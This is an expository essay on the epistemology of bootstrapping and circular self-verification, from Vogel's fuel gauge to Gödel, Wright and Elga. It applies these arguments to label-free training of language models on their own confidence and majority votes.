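The diagnosis does not cover Raymond, whose stranger might have answered no. It would cover him if the island had only knights and knaves, since both always say yes. It also fits awkwardly if Roxanne has never thought about theories of justification. She then doesn't know that condition 3 holds, so her inquiry isn't no-lose, but her reasoning is no better. Titelbaum can accept this, because he is testing theories and does not claim to have found the only fault in bootstrapping.

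### Would she have believed it anyway?

A related diagnosis applies even if Roxanne has never heard of epistemology. Titelbaum traces it to Robert Nozick, who proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if they wouldn't believe it if it were false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity. Salerno, in *Truth-tracking and the Problem of Reflective Knowledge*, states it as a conditional about what would happen if $p$ were false:

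$$\neg p \ \Box\!\!\rightarrow\ \neg B p$$

Here $Bp$ means that the person believes $p$. Roxanne's belief fails the test because, if her gauge were broken, she would still find a match every day and conclude that it was reliable. Cohen's belief about the table fails too, because he would give his son the same answer in front of a white table under red lights. Raymond's belief also fails, since a knave would have told him the same thing and a fool might have. Knowledge of one's own consciousness passes, because a person believes nothing while unconscious.

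Sensitivity therefore gives the expected verdict in every case so far, including those that the idea of no-lose investigations doesn't cover. But it seems too strict as a requirement on all knowledge. A baker who put a loaf in a hot oven an hour ago knows, without looking, that the dough is no longer raw. Yet if the dough had somehow stayed raw, the baker would still believe that it had baked. Salerno reports that Vogel's 2000 paper itself makes a strong case against conditions of this kind. Nozick's theory also gives up closure, which is one of the unwelcome options in Melchior's trilemma.

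The condition is more plausible as a requirement for checks than for knowledge. The baker has good general evidence about ovens and doesn't claim to have inspected the loaf. Roxanne does claim to have checked her gauge, but her check would have come out the same if the gauge were broken, so it gave her no evidence about whether it is.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

A reliabilist might reply to Vogel that bootstrapping is an unreliable process. It leads to the conclusion that a gauge is reliable whether or not it is, so it often produces false beliefs. Reliabilism would then condemn it after all. Briesen defends this reply in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*. Vogel had objected, among other things, that every step in Roxanne's reasoning is reliable, so it is hard to see how the whole could be unreliable.

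In 2010 Jonathan Weisberg answered with a restriction on inductive reasoning that he called No Feedback. Roughly, if a body of evidence doesn't make a conclusion probable by itself, inferring other things from that evidence and using them as extra support can't make it probable either. Roxanne's evidence is ten positions of a needle, which don't make it probable that the gauge is reliable. She infers ten fuel levels from them and then treats those levels as new data. Briesen explains that, on this account, her reasoning fails at the final, inductive step. Dipstick measurements would have been new data, so the principle wouldn't forbid the same generalisation from them.

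Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, object that Weisberg rejects too much, and argue that more modest restrictions on this type of reasoning are enough to protect reliabilism. Titelbaum's version of the story raises another difficulty, because Roxanne knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong and so doesn't need a final inductive step. Barnett notes that Weisberg allows for rejecting an earlier step instead, but this means giving up closure.

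Barnett also thinks it is implausible to stop Roxanne's reasoning at the last step. If a gauge had five possible readings and showed one at random each day, it would be right ten days in a row about once in ten million tries. If Roxanne is allowed to believe her gauge made no mistakes in ten days, it would be very odd for her to stay undecided about whether it is reliable.

If Roxanne is entitled to each daily belief, she is entitled to all ten together, because ten days are too few for the small risks of error to add up to much. A gauge that is right 99.9% of the time has a 99% chance of ten correct readings in a row. The risks matter more in a long book, whose author may reasonably believe every sentence and still expect the book to contain a mistake. That leaves the beginning of the argument as the place to look for the mistake, where Roxanne believes that the tank is full because a gauge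 she knows nothing about reads F.

### Nothing special about circularity

Barnett therefore concludes that a person may believe what a source reports only if they already have justification for thinking the source reliable. On this view, using an unverified source to assess its own reliability is wrong because it is wrong to use such a source to settle any question. Roxanne breaks this rule on the first day, before she has drawn any conclusion about the gauge. Raymond breaks it as soon as he believes the stranger, and he would also have broken it by believing him about the weather.

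The rule needs refining, because people can bootstrap without fully believing anything. Barnett's Alice knows that a stranger is either a knight or a knave, with even chances. He says that it will rain, and she becomes slightly more confident of rain. She must then also become slightly more confident that he is a knight, since only a knight would be right. Barnett therefore proposes that confidence in a source's report should equal the source's expected reliability,

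$$ER = \sum_n \Pr(\text{the source is } n\% \text{ reliable}) \times n\%$$

as long as there is no other reason to think one answer more likely to be true than another. For Alice this is ½ × 100% + ½ × 0% = 50%, so the forecast should not affect her confidence at all.

The same calculation shows where Roxanne's unearned confidence comes from. Suppose she thinks her gauge is equally likely to be perfect or to pick one of its five readings at random, and that all five fuel levels are equally likely each day. When it reads F, she should be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60% confident that the tank is full. She should stay 50% confident that the gauge is perfect, however many days she watches, because a perfect gauge and a random one are equally likely to produce any given series of readings. If she instead rounds 60% up to 100% every day, treating each reading as certainly true, she multiplies the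 odds in favour of a perfect gauge by five each day. After ten days they are nearly ten million to one.

Barnett responds to one apparent objection, that self-verification carries a special penalty, by attributing the penalty to an ordinary statistical bias. On an island with only knights and fools in equal numbers, a stranger's statement that somebody else is a knight deserves a confidence of 3/4. His statement that he himself is a knight deserves only 2/3, although he is equally reliable on both subjects. When fools are wrong about other people, they sometimes call a fool a knight and sometimes a knight a fool, but when they are wrong about themselves, they always claim to be knights. A medical test whose errors were all false positives would need the same kind of correction.

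Barnett's diagnosis explains more than the others. It covers both Roxanne and Raymond, identifies the first mistake each of them makes, and allows for partial trust. But if the rule applied to perception, memory and reasoning as well as to gauges and strangers, nobody could ever have a first justified belief. Barnett avoids this by applying it only to external sources, but that restriction needs its own defence.

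### A parallel in logic

Mathematical logic has an exact result about whether a theory can vouch for itself. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of proof, and it is consistent if no statement can be both proved and disproved in it. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that a theory $T$ containing a modest amount of arithmetic can express its own consistency as a statement about numbers, usually written $\text{Con}(T)$. By his second incompleteness theorem, $\text{Con}(T)$ has no proof in $T$ if $T$ is consistent and a program could list its axioms.

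The proof uses a sentence $G$ that is true exactly when $T$ does not prove $G$. Gödel had already shown that if $T$ is consistent, it does not prove $G$. That argument is elementary enough to carry out inside $T$, so $T$ proves "if $\text{Con}(T)$, then $G$". If $T$ also proved $\text{Con}(T)$, it would prove $G$, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

An inconsistent theory, by contrast, can prove that it is consistent, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Raymond's stranger might have been telling the truth when he said he was a knight, but a proof of $\text{Con}(T)$ in $T$ would show that $T$ is inconsistent.

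Mathematicians can still prove a theory consistent by using assumptions from outside it. Gerhard Gentzen did this for ordinary arithmetic in 1936, using a principle of induction that it cannot prove. His proof is informative because it could not have come from arithmetic alone, but it convinces only people who already accept that principle.

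## Can a source be trusted before it has been checked?

Without Barnett's exemption for people's own faculties, Roxanne would have to certify her eyesight before she could believe what she saw on a dipstick. She could feel for the wet mark instead, but then she would have to certify her sense of touch. Eventually she would have to rely on a sense she was still trying to certify.

### The problem of the criterion

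Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. The Pyrrhonian sceptics of antiquity noticed that people disagree about every subject, and that settling a disagreement takes a criterion for telling true beliefs from false ones. But people also disagree about criteria, and to find the right one they would already need to know which beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the problem as two claims about any source $K$:

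1. A person can know that a belief based on $K$ is true only if they first know that $K$ is reliable.
2. A person can know that $K$ is reliable only if they first know that some beliefs based on $K$ are true.

Together they imply that nobody knows anything through any source. Using a different source to verify the beliefs based on $K$ only raises the same problem for that source. Roxanne's bootstrapping at least had premises to start from, but here each piece of knowledge requires the other first, so neither can be acquired.

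Claim 1 is the strict version of Cohen's principle KR, and it seems too demanding even apart from the regress. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, gives the example of a young child who sees a red cube. She seems to know that the cube is there, although she may be unable even to form the thought that her eyesight is reliable. A defender of the principle could require only that some justification be available to her, even if she could never put it into words. But the defender would then have to explain where that justification comes from, which brings back the regress.

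Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, adds a more general reason to think that trust must start somewhere. If a belief is justified, some facts that are not themselves about knowledge or justification must be enough to justify it, such as what the person is experiencing and what caused the belief. There would be no such facts if a sign could give knowledge only to someone who already knew it was reliable. Van Cleve allows that a coherentist might escape this argument, because the coherence of a whole system of beliefs could be the underlying fact.

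Anyone who isn't a sceptic has to give up one of the two claims. Reliabilists hold that a source can give knowledge before anyone has shown it to be reliable. Reid, Wright and Cohen instead look for some assurance about a source that doesn't depend on truths already learned from it.

### Circular support as the price of knowledge

James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that knowledge is either easy or impossible. He accepted that it is easy, partly because theories that sound stricter, such as coherentism, permit easy knowledge too. In Altschul's reconstruction, Van Cleve also asks critics of easy knowledge how people could know that their perception is reliable, if they do know it, except from what they have perceived.

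Altschul nevertheless finds the conclusion so hard to accept that scepticism seems no worse. Someone who wonders whether his eyes are reliable needs something like an optometrist's opinion, not a look at more objects. *Against epistemic circularity* (Bondy and Delaplante, 2011) compares a track record drawn from a single source to sniffing milk with a heavy cold, when good and bad milk smell the same.

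Avoiding scepticism may require less than Van Cleve supposed. Briesen, who thinks reliabilists should condemn bootstrapping, distinguishes two kinds of sceptic. One denies that people have justified beliefs about the world, while the other denies only that people are justified in thinking they have such beliefs. The usual argument for the first, more radical view is that people are justified in believing they have hands only if they are justified in believing they aren't brains in vats, fed false experiences by a scientist. According to this argument, justifying that second belief would take evidence, which neither experience nor pure thought supplies. A reliabilist can answer, without circularity, that justification doesn't always require evidence.

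The reliabilist reasons in a circle only if they go on to prove that people aren't brains in vats, for example from the premise that they have hands. Briesen is willing to give up that proof. On this view, people can know things by perception without circular support, which they would need only to show that they have this knowledge.

### When might circular reasoning be harmless?

Michael Bergmann, who also defends circular support, has tried to say which cases are acceptable. His example of a bad case resembles Raymond's mistake, except that it begins with doubt. A juror doubts a witness called Hank, then comes to trust him after hearing that Hank has claimed to be trustworthy. As Bondy and Delaplante explain, Bergmann thinks this reasoning is bad because of the juror's doubt. He holds that circular reasoning is malignant if a person is, or should be, seriously questioning the source, which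 means disbelieving that it is reliable or suspending judgement about it. Otherwise he considers it benign.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with colour vision. A woman who has never had reason to doubt her colour vision is justified in the beliefs she bases on it, and can reason from them. If she comes to doubt it, she loses her justification for all of those beliefs, so she can't use them to remove the doubt.

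Roxanne is hard to fit into this scheme, because she is ignorant about her gauge but doesn't doubt it. Bondy and Delaplante conclude that doubt makes no difference to whether circular reasoning is acceptable. Bergmann could reply that Roxanne should be questioning her gauge, since anyone testing an instrument ought to suspend judgement until the result is in. But the same would apply to anyone testing their eyesight, so circular reasoning would be harmless only for people who weren't asking the question it is supposed to answer.

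*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* draws the line elsewhere. It holds that using a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability is foolish, and that believing a witness is reliable just because he says so is dogmatic. But if the witness gives a rich body of testimony, a listener who uses it critically can judge him by it. This is plausible because a long testimony can go wrong, with dates that clash or a story that changes. Alvin Goldman has similarly suggested that if eyesight erred at random, people would end up with many inconsistent beliefs and would notice. Consistency is weaker evidence against systematic error, however, because a witness who has carefully rehearsed one false story might never contradict himself.

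### Sosa's two kinds of knowledge

Ernest Sosa accepts the circle and calls it virtuous. He distinguishes animal knowledge, a true belief that comes from a reliable ability, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a coherent view of one's own abilities as reliable. According to a review of his book *Reflective Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he wants both because something is missing if a person has animal knowledge of a fact but can only answer "Maybe I do and maybe I don't" when asked whether she knows it. To do better, she can use what she has learned through perception, including facts about eyes, light and her own past successes, to understand why her perception is reliable.

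Cohen and Van Cleve have both objected that she reaches reflective knowledge by the same reasoning as Roxanne, and just as easily. She starts with animal knowledge of particular facts and infers that perception is reliable, and that conclusion makes her beliefs coherent enough to count as reflective knowledge. Kornblith (2009) argues in *Sosa in perspective* that the distinction between animal and reflective knowledge can't serve the purpose Sosa gives it.

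Battaly (2012), in *Sosa's reflective knowledge*, examines Sosa's answer to the crystal-ball gazer and argues that epistemic circularity is damaging after all, although it does not stop people from having justified perceptual beliefs. On Sosa's definitions, the gazer differs from someone with good eyesight because the ball is unreliable, so the gazer has no animal knowledge of the weather. But the gazer can build an equally coherent story about the ball and will feel just as entitled to replace "maybe" with "yes". Sosa's account therefore explains what successful reflection is, but gives people no way to tell that their own reflection has succeeded.

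### Trust that nobody has to earn

Reid mocked the attempt to prove reason trustworthy and thought no proof was needed. He took the reliability of human faculties to be a first principle, which people know without deriving it from anything else. It is easy to understand how people could know a truth like "all triangles have three angles" in this way, since it could not have been false. But human faculties could have been unreliable, and nobody can tell that they are reliable just by thinking about what reliability means. Reid therefore credited people with a special faculty for recognising first principles, which he called common sense.

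Common sense seems to be the only available basis for believing that common sense is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to believing that a guru is reliable because he says he is. Reid could fairly reply that he isn't arguing in a circle, because he offers no argument, and that every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. But the guru's followers can also declare his reliability a first principle.

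Crispin Wright agrees that evidence runs out, but concludes that people have a right to rely on their basic sources without already knowing them to be reliable. He takes the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notebooks, which compare certain assumptions to the hinges of a door, because they have to stay in place for people to inquire into anything, as hinges do for a door to turn. In *Replies Part IV*, Wright calls this right an entitlement and compares it to a moral right, which people can have and exercise without knowing it. A child is entitled to believe her eyes even if she has never heard of illusions.

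Wright is stricter about what people can learn from the sources they rely on. Suppose someone measures the sides of a garden water tank to work out how much it holds. Her method depends on conditions such as the tape measure being accurate and the tank having a regular shape. Wright calls these authenticity-conditions. Doubting one of them means doubting either the method or the significance of its result, whatever the result is. The measurements might cast doubt on a condition if two readings of the same edge differ. They may also support one condition if she takes others for granted. But Wright argues that every method has some conditions that nothing in its use can support. For example, if every centimetre on the tape were marked slightly too long, the readings would still be consistent.

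This explains why Roxanne goes wrong on the first day. She can learn the fuel level from the gauge only if the gauge is accurate, so she can't then use the fuel level as a reason to think it is accurate. It also helps answer an objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that once people are entitled to trust perception, nothing in Wright's theory stops them from also using a track record as evidence that perception is reliable. Wright can answer that people should have no more confidence in the record than they already had in the conditions it depends on.

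Other critics, including Duncan Pritchard, say that entitlement is merely practical. Refusing to trust anything would stop inquiry, but an indispensable belief can still be false. William Alston gave a practical defence of relying on perception and later abandoned it. Wright replies that inquiry aims at truth and understanding, so a reason that serves those aims is an epistemic reason, unlike the hope of heaven in Pascal's wager. A sceptic can accept this and still object that trusting perception serves those aims only if perception is reliable.

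Michael Williams raises a different worry. If people are entitled to take matter and other minds for granted, perhaps they are also entitled to take gods and fairies for granted. Wright answers that Williams's own theory has to exclude leprechauns too, but he does not say what distinction would exclude them. Alston's crystal-ball gazer could therefore still claim an entitlement, unless Wright can explain why people are entitled to trust their eyesight but not a crystal ball.

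### Certifying perception without looking

In his 2010 paper, Cohen tried to show that people can have justification, independent of perception, for believing that perception is reliable. He used suppositional reasoning, which means assuming something for the sake of argument, drawing a conclusion, and stating the two as a conditional. For example, someone who knows that a dog is a pit bull can suppose that most pit bulls are dangerous and infer that this one probably is. They then know that if most pit bulls are dangerous, this dog probably is. They would know this even if most pit bulls were in fact gentle.

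Cohen applies the method to a rule that many of his opponents accept, that something's looking red justifies believing it to be red unless there is evidence to the contrary. Van Cleve sets out a compact version of the argument:

1. Suppose that a certain card looks red.
2. Then it is red. (This follows by the rule.)
3. So if the card looks red, it is red. (This no longer depends on the supposition.)
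4. The same reasoning works for any card, so any card that looks red is red.

The argument does not depend on anyone having looked at a card. If it works, people were justified in trusting their colour vision before they opened their eyes, and the problem of the criterion disappears. Roxanne-style reasoning about colours would then be harmless, but it would add nothing to the justification people already had.

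Van Cleve objects to the second line. On the theories Cohen borrows from, the experience of a card's looking red justifies the belief that it is red. Someone who only supposes that a card looks red isn't having that experience, so the rule doesn't let her conclude that it is red. In an ordinary logical proof, one can draw conclusions from a supposition because one knows that they follow from it. Here she would need to know that things that look red usually are red, which the argument was supposed to establish.

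Van Cleve illustrates the point with Descartes, who held that people are certain of whatever they clearly and distinctly perceive, but only while they are perceiving it. An atheist can be certain of a theorem while following its proof, but not the next day, when he remembers only that it was once clear to him. Descartes can still be certain of it then, because he believes he has proved, by way of God's existence, that whatever people clearly perceive is true. With suppositional reasoning, the atheist could derive the same principle in four lines, without appealing to God. Van Cleve thinks Descartes would rightly reject this shortcut.

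He also suspects that Cohen's position is incoherent. Cohen says that an object's looking red is enough to justify believing that it is red, but also that nobody has this justification without already having justification for thinking perception reliable. Cohen could reconcile these claims by saying that everyone automatically has the prior justification, but this depends on the disputed argument. Even if the argument worked, it would not help anyone choose between sources. A crystal-ball gazer could suppose that the ball shows rain, infer rain, and conclude that the ball is reliable. Unlike the rule for perception, the gazer's rule is a bad one, but the gazer can't discover this by suppositional reasoning.

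### Using a source and certifying it

Much of this disagreement is easier to follow if we separate using a source from certifying it. Wright imagines a visitor to a zoo who sees some zebras. She may know what they are without having considered whether they are mules in disguise. But if she claims to know it, and someone asks whether she takes her eyes to be working and the animals to be genuine, she has to say "of course", and looking at the animals won't show that she is right. *Internal-External* (Wright, 2008) similarly separates the sceptic who argues that people cannot meet a standard for belief from the sceptic who argues that they are in no position to claim that they meet it.

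Martin Davies describes the difference as one between deciding what to believe and settling a question. In deciding what to believe, a person may accept whatever follows from her beliefs. In settling a question, she starts by supposing that the answer might be no, and can then use only evidence that still counts under that supposition. McBride (2017), in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, applies this to Cohen's red table. A shopper who believes that the table is red may go on to believe that it isn't a white table under red lights. But he hasn't settled the question about the lights, because once he supposes that they may be red, he can no longer tell the table's colour from its appearance. So a person can be right to use a source even when bootstrapping fails to certify it.

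Reasons to doubt a source also affect whether it can be used. Reliabilists usually add that a reliable process justifies a belief only if the person has no evidence against it. Cohen's rule about colours and Wright's entitlement to trust the senses have the same exception. If the shopper learns that red lamps hang over the display, staring at the table won't restore his justification. He has to switch off the lamps or carry the table outside. The theories disagree only about a person who has no evidence either way. Barnett would forbid her to believe an unfamiliar gauge, whereas a simple reliabilist would allow it if the gauge was in fact reliable.

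### Why a gauge is not like eyesight

McBride concludes that people object to circular support mainly where better evidence is available, which suggests a reason for treating gauges more strictly than perception. Cohen noticed that "it looks red, so it is red, so I am not a brain in a vat" sounds less bad than the same reasoning used to rule out red lights in the shop. McBride's examples suggest that the difference depends on what other evidence one could get, rather than on how sweeping the vat possibility is. If a brain in a vat would see a line of text revealing its situation, inferring from a table's colour that one is not in such a vat sounds bad again, since one could have noted that no text had appeared. And if nobody could get any other evidence about the lights in the shop, the reasoning about them sounds more acceptable.

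Roxanne could have checked her fuel gauge with a dipstick, or by filling the tank and seeing what the needle did, so she falls short of a standard she could have met. Someone who trusts perception as a whole does not, because nobody could check all of perception without perceiving something. Parts of perception can still be checked. An optometrist can test one person's colour vision by relying on other people's, so a person who has reason to doubt hers can be expected to have it tested.

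But a lack of alternatives can't be the whole explanation. A prisoner whose only source of news is a crystal ball has no better reason to believe it than anyone else does. McBride claims only that people feel less pressure to deny that someone knows something when no better evidence exists. Perception has other advantages over a gauge. Giving up perception would end almost all inquiry, whereas Roxanne can find out how much fuel she has without her gauge. Perception also includes several senses, which would often conflict if they erred at random, while Roxanne never compares her gauge with anything.

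A driver who relies on her fuel gauge must trust her eyes and also assume that the needle follows the fuel level. Even if she has a right to trust her eyes without checking them, that right doesn't extend to the gauge, which she could test with a dipstick. A language model's confidence is like the gauge in this respect. Pretraining may have made it informative, but developers can still compare it with correct answers wherever they have them.

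## Does training on confidence repeat the bootstrapping error?

Label-free training does not check the model's answers against correct ones, just as Roxanne does not check her gauge against a dipstick. But Roxanne then draws a conclusion about the gauge, whereas a training program only changes the model.

### Roxanne's steps and the training steps

Majority voting is the closest parallel. Suppose Roxanne's gauge reads F, and 36 is the most frequent of a model's 64 answers to a problem.

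| Roxanne | Majority-vote training |
|---|---|
| She sees that the gauge reads F. | The program counts the answers and finds that 36 is the most frequent. |
| She believes that the tank is full. | It records 36 as the pseudo-label. |
| She compares the reading with her belief and finds a match. | It compares each answer with 36 and rewards those that match. |
| She counts a success for the gauge. | It makes the solutions that end in 36 more likely. |
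| She does the same on other days. | It does the same with other problems. |
| She concludes that the gauge is reliable. | It draws no conclusion, but the model now gives its favoured answers more often. |

Barnett thinks Roxanne goes wrong as soon as she believes the tank is full because an unchecked gauge reads F. The program does much the same when it treats 36 as correct because an unchecked model favours it. Both then compare a source with something copied from that source.

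Roxanne's comparison differs from the program's because she has only one reading a day, and it always matches. The program has 64 answers, and if 25 of them are 40 but another answer wins the vote, those 25 earn nothing. The reward can't count against the winning answer, though, because that answer is compared with itself. Intuitor has no pseudo-label, but it also favours whichever solution in a group scores highest.

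Training on confidence can change a model's confidence as if it had inferred that it is reliable, even though it never makes that inference. Suppose that on each of 100 problems, the model's most common answer makes up 60% of its samples, and that this answer is right on 60 of the problems. The model's confidence in its most common answers is then perfectly calibrated. Someone who discovered that these answers were always right could raise that confidence to 100%, but training can do so without any such discovery. If the most common answers stay the same, they are still right on only 60 problems, so the confidence is now 40 points too high. Roxanne makes the same mistake in Barnett's calculation when she rounds her confidence in each reading up to 100%, although it should be 60%.

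### A run that cannot go against the method

Training on confidence works only if the model's more confident solutions are right more often. A developer can't confirm this by watching the reward during a run, because the reward predictably rises whether the model is concentrating on right answers or wrong ones.

This looks like a no-lose investigation because the developer begins without justification for the assumption and knows that the run will not justify her in rejecting it. But Titelbaum also requires her to know that the run will justify the assumption if it is true, and that depends on the theory of justification. It will on a reliabilist theory that lets a good gauge be used to justify belief in its own reliability, and Titelbaum would treat that as a reason to reject the theory. On stricter theories, the run can't support the assumption, and Titelbaum sees nothing troubling in an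 inquiry that can neither support nor undermine a claim. His argument is therefore no objection to a developer who runs the training only to change the model and infers nothing about its confidence.

Only a confident wrong answer would be evidence against the assumption, and the program can't detect one without an answer key. If a model's answers scatter so widely that none gets more than a few votes, the run does show that the model is unreliable on that problem. But widely scattered answers also mean low confidence, which is what the assumption predicts for problems the model can't solve.

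A test can be worth running even if it is in fact going to succeed. Titelbaum imagines someone about to drill for oil directly above a deposit. The drilling is bound to find oil, but the driller doesn't know that, so it is still a good investigation. Similarly, a good model will pass a test on problems with known answers, but the developer can't be sure of this beforehand, and a bad model would fail.

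### What agreement can reveal

Agreement between separately sampled answers is better evidence than Roxanne's matches. We can calculate how much better with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose a model answers questions with four options each, and a developer considers three hypotheses equally likely: the model is reliable and usually chooses the right option, it chooses at random, or it is biased and usually chooses the same wrong option each time it sees a question. The developer samples two answers to a question. They agree with a probability of 0.9 if the model is reliable or biased, and 0.25 if it is random. She then repeats the test on new questions.

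| What the developer has seen | Reliable | Random | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One agreement | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Two agreements | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Five agreements | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| One disagreement | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

Each agreement multiplies the odds of "reliable" against "random" by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6. It multiplies the odds of "reliable" against "biased" by 0.9/0.9, which leaves them unchanged. Agreement is therefore evidence against noise but not against bias. Similarly, the stranger's "yes" made it less likely that he was a fool, but didn't help Raymond tell whether he was a knight or a knave.

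This limits how much the developer can trust the answers. Suppose that when two answers agree, they are right if the model is reliable, wrong if it is biased, and right a quarter of the time if it is random. After one agreement, the probability that the agreed answer is right is about 0.47. More agreements bring it closer to 0.5 but never above it. If she had initially thought "reliable" nine times as likely as "biased", the limit would be 0.9. The limit depends entirely on what she already had reason to think about bias, so sampling more answers from the model won't change it.

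Roxanne's matches are even less informative. Her reading matches her belief with probability 1 whether the gauge is reliable, random or biased, so the likelihood ratio between any two of these hypotheses is 1 and the probability of each stays at one third.

Training also makes agreement less informative. A model that answered at random will agree with itself far more often after training rewards it for repeating its most frequent answers. If its rate of agreement on those questions reaches 0.9 as well, all three hypotheses predict agreement equally well, and agreement is no better as evidence than Roxanne's matches. A developer who wants to know whether a model was guessing should therefore look at how often its answers agreed before training, even though the trained model will look more convincing.

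### Is one's own opinion evidence?

Some philosophical arguments about whether people may treat their own opinions as evidence also apply to models. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) imagines two friends who judge the same horse races and consider themselves equally good at it. When they disagree about who won, Elga argues, each should think the other just as likely to be right. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident in her own verdict whenever they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70, and would conclude that she was the better judge without having learned the result of any race. Elga calls this absurd, and thinks it would be absurd even if she had in fact judged the races better. He compares it to checking one's colour vision by noting that its outputs agree with themselves.

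A certainty-based reward similarly settles disagreements between a model's solutions by the model's own certainty. Elga's argument does not entirely rule this out. In his refined view, a person's confidence that she is right should equal the confidence she would have had before thinking the issue through, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Those circumstances can include how sure each person was. In an example he discusses from David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a modest restaurant bill and get $28 and $280. One finds the other's answer insane. She may trust her own answer if she already had reason to expect that answers that seem insane to her are usually wrong.

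So confidence can break a tie, provided there was already reason to think that confident answers are right more often. He and colleagues found that all these training methods depend on the same assumption. On Elga's account, the reason for that assumption has to come from outside the disagreements it is used to settle.

Some of Elga's critics think it can be reasonable to keep a belief that an equally reliable person rejects. Boyce and Hazlett, in *Multi-Peer Disagreement and the Preface Paradox*, defend this view against a related objection, that someone who disagrees with many such people would have to believe that she was right every time. They reply that she can believe each of her claims and still expect some of them to be false, as a careful author does. They leave Elga's own objection aside, and their reply doesn't seem to answer it. His judge concludes only that she was right in most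 of her disagreements with one friend, which is enough to make her think that the friend is a worse judge.

Elga's judge can learn something from her friend's verdicts, but it is less clear that she can learn anything from her own. In Christensen's example, someone does a sum in his head, becomes fairly confident that the answer is 43, and then reflects that he got 43. The reflection shouldn't make him more confident, although hearing that a reliable friend also got 43 should. Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Is evidence about one's own doxastic states inert?*, argues against treating the two cases differently. People don't always know exactly what they think. She argues that if another person's opinion about shared evidence can help show what that evidence supports, then discovering one's own opinion can too.

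The obvious worry, which she raises herself, is that a person could then keep consulting the same opinion and become more confident each time. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives a formula that shows how quickly this would happen. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* considers treating one's own reasoning like a measuring instrument. If $p$ is the probability of a claim before the reading, and $r$ is the probability that the instrument reads correctly, then after a reading in favour of the claim its probability should be

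$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)(1-r)}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$, one favourable reading raises the probability to 0.9. Counting the same reading again raises it to about 0.99, although there is no new evidence. With $r = 0.5$, the reading is no better than chance, and the probability stays at $p$.

Sampling a new answer from a model is more like redoing a calculation than reflecting on having done it. The new answer could come out differently, so it can reveal a slip, but it won't reveal a mistake in what the model learned, just as someone who learned the wrong multiplication table won't discover this by multiplying again. If a program trains the model on its first answer and then samples the same problem again, the new answer already reflects that training, so treating it as further support is close to counting the first answer twice.

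The formula requires a value for $r$, which the reading doesn't supply. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether people should regard their own faculties and other people's as an outsider would regard two thermometers. If they should, it seems they can't trust their own convictions over someone else's without a prior reason to think themselves more likely to be right. White suggests that considerations of probability may make this problem less bad than it looks. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that the thermometer approach fails for doubts about one's own rationality, because a person would have to be rationally uncertain about what rationality requires. Developers don't face that difficulty when they assess a model, because they are outsiders and can estimate $r$ by comparing the model's readings with known answers.

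### Does a model have beliefs to justify?

The complaint about Roxanne is that she has a belief without justification. If a language model has no beliefs, perhaps its training can't go wrong in the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs, and Millière and Buckner (2026) survey their views in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Some sceptics think that attributing beliefs to a model is a category mistake. Cappelen and Dever, by contrast, argue that if people are right to say that a model answered their question, they are also right to attribute to it the beliefs that answering presupposes. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that models have internal states that represent the world, but doubt that these are full beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the question.

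Stability seems to improve with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* reported in 2025 that larger models more often gave consistent answers to related questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one hidden quantity, a degree of belief inferred from a model's outputs, could predict its responses to new prompts. It generally predicted the outputs of more capable models better, and Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* notes, however, that the use of the word "belief" for language models is still debated.

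A stable state could still respond badly to evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced, questions with evidence of varying quality. Good evidence raised the models' confidence, as it should, but misleading evidence had less predictable effects. On school-level word problems, misleading evidence raised GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

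Even if models have degrees of belief, the usual measures may not capture them. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that all three common methods are unreliable. A model's statement of its own confidence is a random sample. The agreement between samples depends on settings the user chooses. Token probabilities apply to specific wordings, so it is unclear how to turn them into confidence in a claim that could be worded in many ways.

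Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model's answers agree more often. Suppose a model answers with a single token and gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. At half the normal temperature, the first answer's probability is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. At a tenth of the normal temperature, it is about 0.98. The user hasn't changed anything the model has learned, so it would be strange to say that the model had become more convinced.

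These doubts weaken the charge that label-free training makes a model believe things without justification. They don't help a user who sees a confidence of 98% and expects 98 right answers out of 100. Even if we set belief aside, the training raises a number that people use as a guide to correctness without giving them any new reason to think the answers are correct.

"Justification" can be narrowed in a similar way. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models can have only the kind that reliabilists recognise, because they reliably pass on information but lack reflective justification, which requires understanding why a claim is true. If that is right, training gives a model better grounds for its answers if and only if it makes the process that produces them more reliable. Vogel's objection to reliabilism doesn't apply here, because it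 concerns Roxanne's inference from facts about fuel to a conclusion about her gauge. The model makes no such inference, though a person watching the training might.

### What may the developer conclude?

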